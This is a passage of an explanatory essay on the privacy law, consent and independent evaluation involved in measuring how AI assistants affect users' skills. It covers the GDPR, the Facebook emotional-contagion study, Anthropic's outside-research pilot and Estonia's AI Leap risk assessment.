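In the EU, part of Ana's file would count as health data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing "data concerning health" unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes, except where consent isn't enough under EU or national law. Another is scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and is subject to safeguards.

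The GDPR defines health data as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status, and regulators read this broadly. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), the person needn't be ill, and a predicted risk of disease counts. *GDPR Compliance*, a guide by the compliance company Legiscope, includes data from mental-health journaling apps. It also cites a 2015 letter in which regulators discussed conclusions about someone's health "regardless of their accuracy". Ana's answers to an anxiety questionnaire are almost certainly health data. Her query score alone probably isn't, but it may become health data once somebody combines it with her mood ratings to flag depression.

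The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including performance at work, so a program that scores a user's skill is profiling that user. The regulation doesn't ban profiling in general, but Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, it is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

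Article 22 of the GDPR would apply if software dismissed an employee for a low score. It probably wouldn't apply if a manager considered the score and then decided to dismiss her, though the GDPR's limits on reusing data for a new purpose could still prevent the manager from getting the score.

### Agreeing to be measured

For a week in January 2012, Facebook tested whether changing people's News Feeds would change what they posted, showing some of 689,003 users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) stated that these users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Software counted the words, so no researcher read the posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, an effect of 0.02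 SD.

The effect was tiny, but the public reaction was fierce. Critics objected that Facebook hadn't asked these users or given them a way to opt out. Its policy didn't mention research until a few months later. The journal published an expression of concern about consent, and Kramer apologized for how the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused.

Facebook's defenders could fairly say that it changed people's feeds all the time and that few users complained until it published a comparison. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues found that people often disapprove of a randomized comparison even when they would accept either option for everyone. A company could conclude from the episode that it should keep experimenting without publishing the results.

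Terms of service are a reasonable basis for checking which of two versions of an assistant crashes more often, but a poor one for tracking whether a user is losing a skill, because she would want to know about the tracking and might well refuse it. To get explicit consent, the developer would have to tell her which data it will link, who will see them and for how long, and let her refuse without losing the assistant. Even then, her consent means little if her employer asks for it.

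Developers should also ask users to renew their consent. Ana may agree to query tests in January without expecting that by June a new classifier will estimate her mood from her messages. But some people will leave at each renewal. If 90% agree each time, only 73% remain after three renewals, and those who leave may be the ones embarrassed by their results. A developer would lose fewer people by asking again only when the purpose changes, while regularly reminding them that they can leave.

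When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, the GDPR requires a parent's consent if the child is under 16, though countries can set the age as low as 13. Even a student old enough to consent can hardly refuse an app that the whole class is using.

Greek rules issued in May 2026 make schools' participation voluntary, require a privacy assessment first, and ban profiling of students and teachers, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report on education. If regulators use the GDPR's definition of profiling, the ban could rule out the graders OpenAI built to follow one student over time. Greece could still randomly choose which schools start first and compare their average exam results with those of schools that start later.

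### Who could hold the data

The developer already has most of the data on its servers, and each copy made elsewhere increases the risk of theft. But the developer also has the most other uses for the data, including pricing, advertising and training. University researchers have more reason to publish, but their security is seldom better, and the developer can cut off their access.

A national statistics office has legal duties of confidentiality and could link test scores to exam results or earnings, but many people would reasonably object to a government office holding their conversations. If users keep their own records and lend them to one study at a time, nobody can use the records without asking them. But a prospective employer could ask to see the records, and users may find that hard to refuse.

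Splitting the data among several parties may be better than giving it all to one. An analyst needs only each person's group, January score and June score to estimate the assistant's average effect on query writing. The developer could send a statistics office a list of participant codes and groups, and the testers could send it scores under the same codes. The office could then estimate the effect without seeing any conversations or showing the developer anyone's score.

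The trial doesn't need to include everyone, because a tiny share of a large product's users is enough to detect even a small effect. Scoring every user all the time raises a much stronger privacy objection than a trial of that size with volunteers.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Some questions, such as why an assistant's users are learning less, require data from conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside groups (Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR) studied conversations without reading them. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers saw only the categories of answer and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their work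 for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but it could not block unwelcome findings.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction, but they varied in how much they understood and learned from what Claude produced. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time. None of the groups followed the same people over months.

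According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), researchers at Imperial College London tested the privacy protections by trying to identify someone from the results, with two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not, but they did link one category to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per category, which will hide more of the rare patterns.

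Accuracy suffered more, because the researchers couldn't easily tell when a badly worded question had produced misleading categories if nobody could read the conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but WildChat users chat more casually, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's users. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected it was badly worded.

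Anthropic also warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question presumes there is one. If researchers asked Claude what each user had learned, it would probably report learning in every conversation. The tool's published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, not users' emotional states.

Each study drew its own random sample, which makes it hard to identify anyone by combining studies. Anthropic would revisit its privacy analysis before supporting longitudinal research. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outsiders can study a snapshot safely, but it didn't test the linked records that would show whether Ana is losing a skill.

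The researchers could draw their own conclusions but had less independence in what they could see. Anthropic chose three groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about which results to share. It edited or withheld 2% to 3% of the open-ended categories, explained why each time, and released the rest publicly. This is reasonable for a pilot, but if a company also chooses who gets access next year, it has some influence over this year's researchers even without a veto.

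### Estonia's risk assessment

Estonia's school program is far larger than any of the trials that measure skill. TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation behind the program known in English as AI Leap, reports that 154 of 156 schools have joined. The start slipped by a few months because rules to protect minors' data weren't ready, according to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*.

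The foundation commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which worked on it from January to June 2026. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists 12 risks. One is that outsiders get hold of the data students enter or generate, or that someone uses it against students' interests. Another is that schools lack the means to meet their legal duties and protect students' rights. Reducing one risk can increase another. For example, using a system built in Estonia could reduce the risk that a foreign provider raises its prices or promotes values that conflict with the country's, but the Estonian system might be less secure.

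The University of Tartu ethics centre's working group analyzed documents and interviewed people in the program, so it could identify possible problems but not how often they occur. The group wants regular checks of the program's actual effects on learning, teachers' work, equality, and Estonian language and culture, according to the foundation's press release, published in Õpetajate Leht as *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

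The foundation calls the assessment independent, and the team did include experts from outside the university, including one from the European Commission's AI Office. But the foundation chose the assessors, and their university helped build the app. The university is also helping to measure the program's effects, according to e-Governance Academy. In a country as small as Estonia, it may be hard to find qualified people with no connection to the program, so an evaluator from abroad would be worth the extra cost.

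### When a company measures its own effects

A company can make its product look good without falsifying anything. If it measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a feature that does nothing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement, and it can publish that one. It can also test people right after practice instead of months later, or choose the weights in a capability index after seeing the scores.

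Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic, for example, reported that its users' ratings of their own capability had fallen. This is evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't tell how many studies a company has not released.

According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report, the company itself advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. OpenAI's report also states that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it contains no results on learning yet. The summary adds that 182 users gave the Estonian app an average rating of 3.07 out of 5.

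Evaluators with no interests of their own may not exist, so removing the supplier's right to refuse matters more than finding them. An outside researcher may want access again next year, or may get more attention for finding harm than for finding nothing. Registering the main outcome in advance limits what either side can do with an inconvenient result. A developer could do this without a government requiring it, by naming one test and one date before the trial begins and letting whoever holds the scores publish them on that date.
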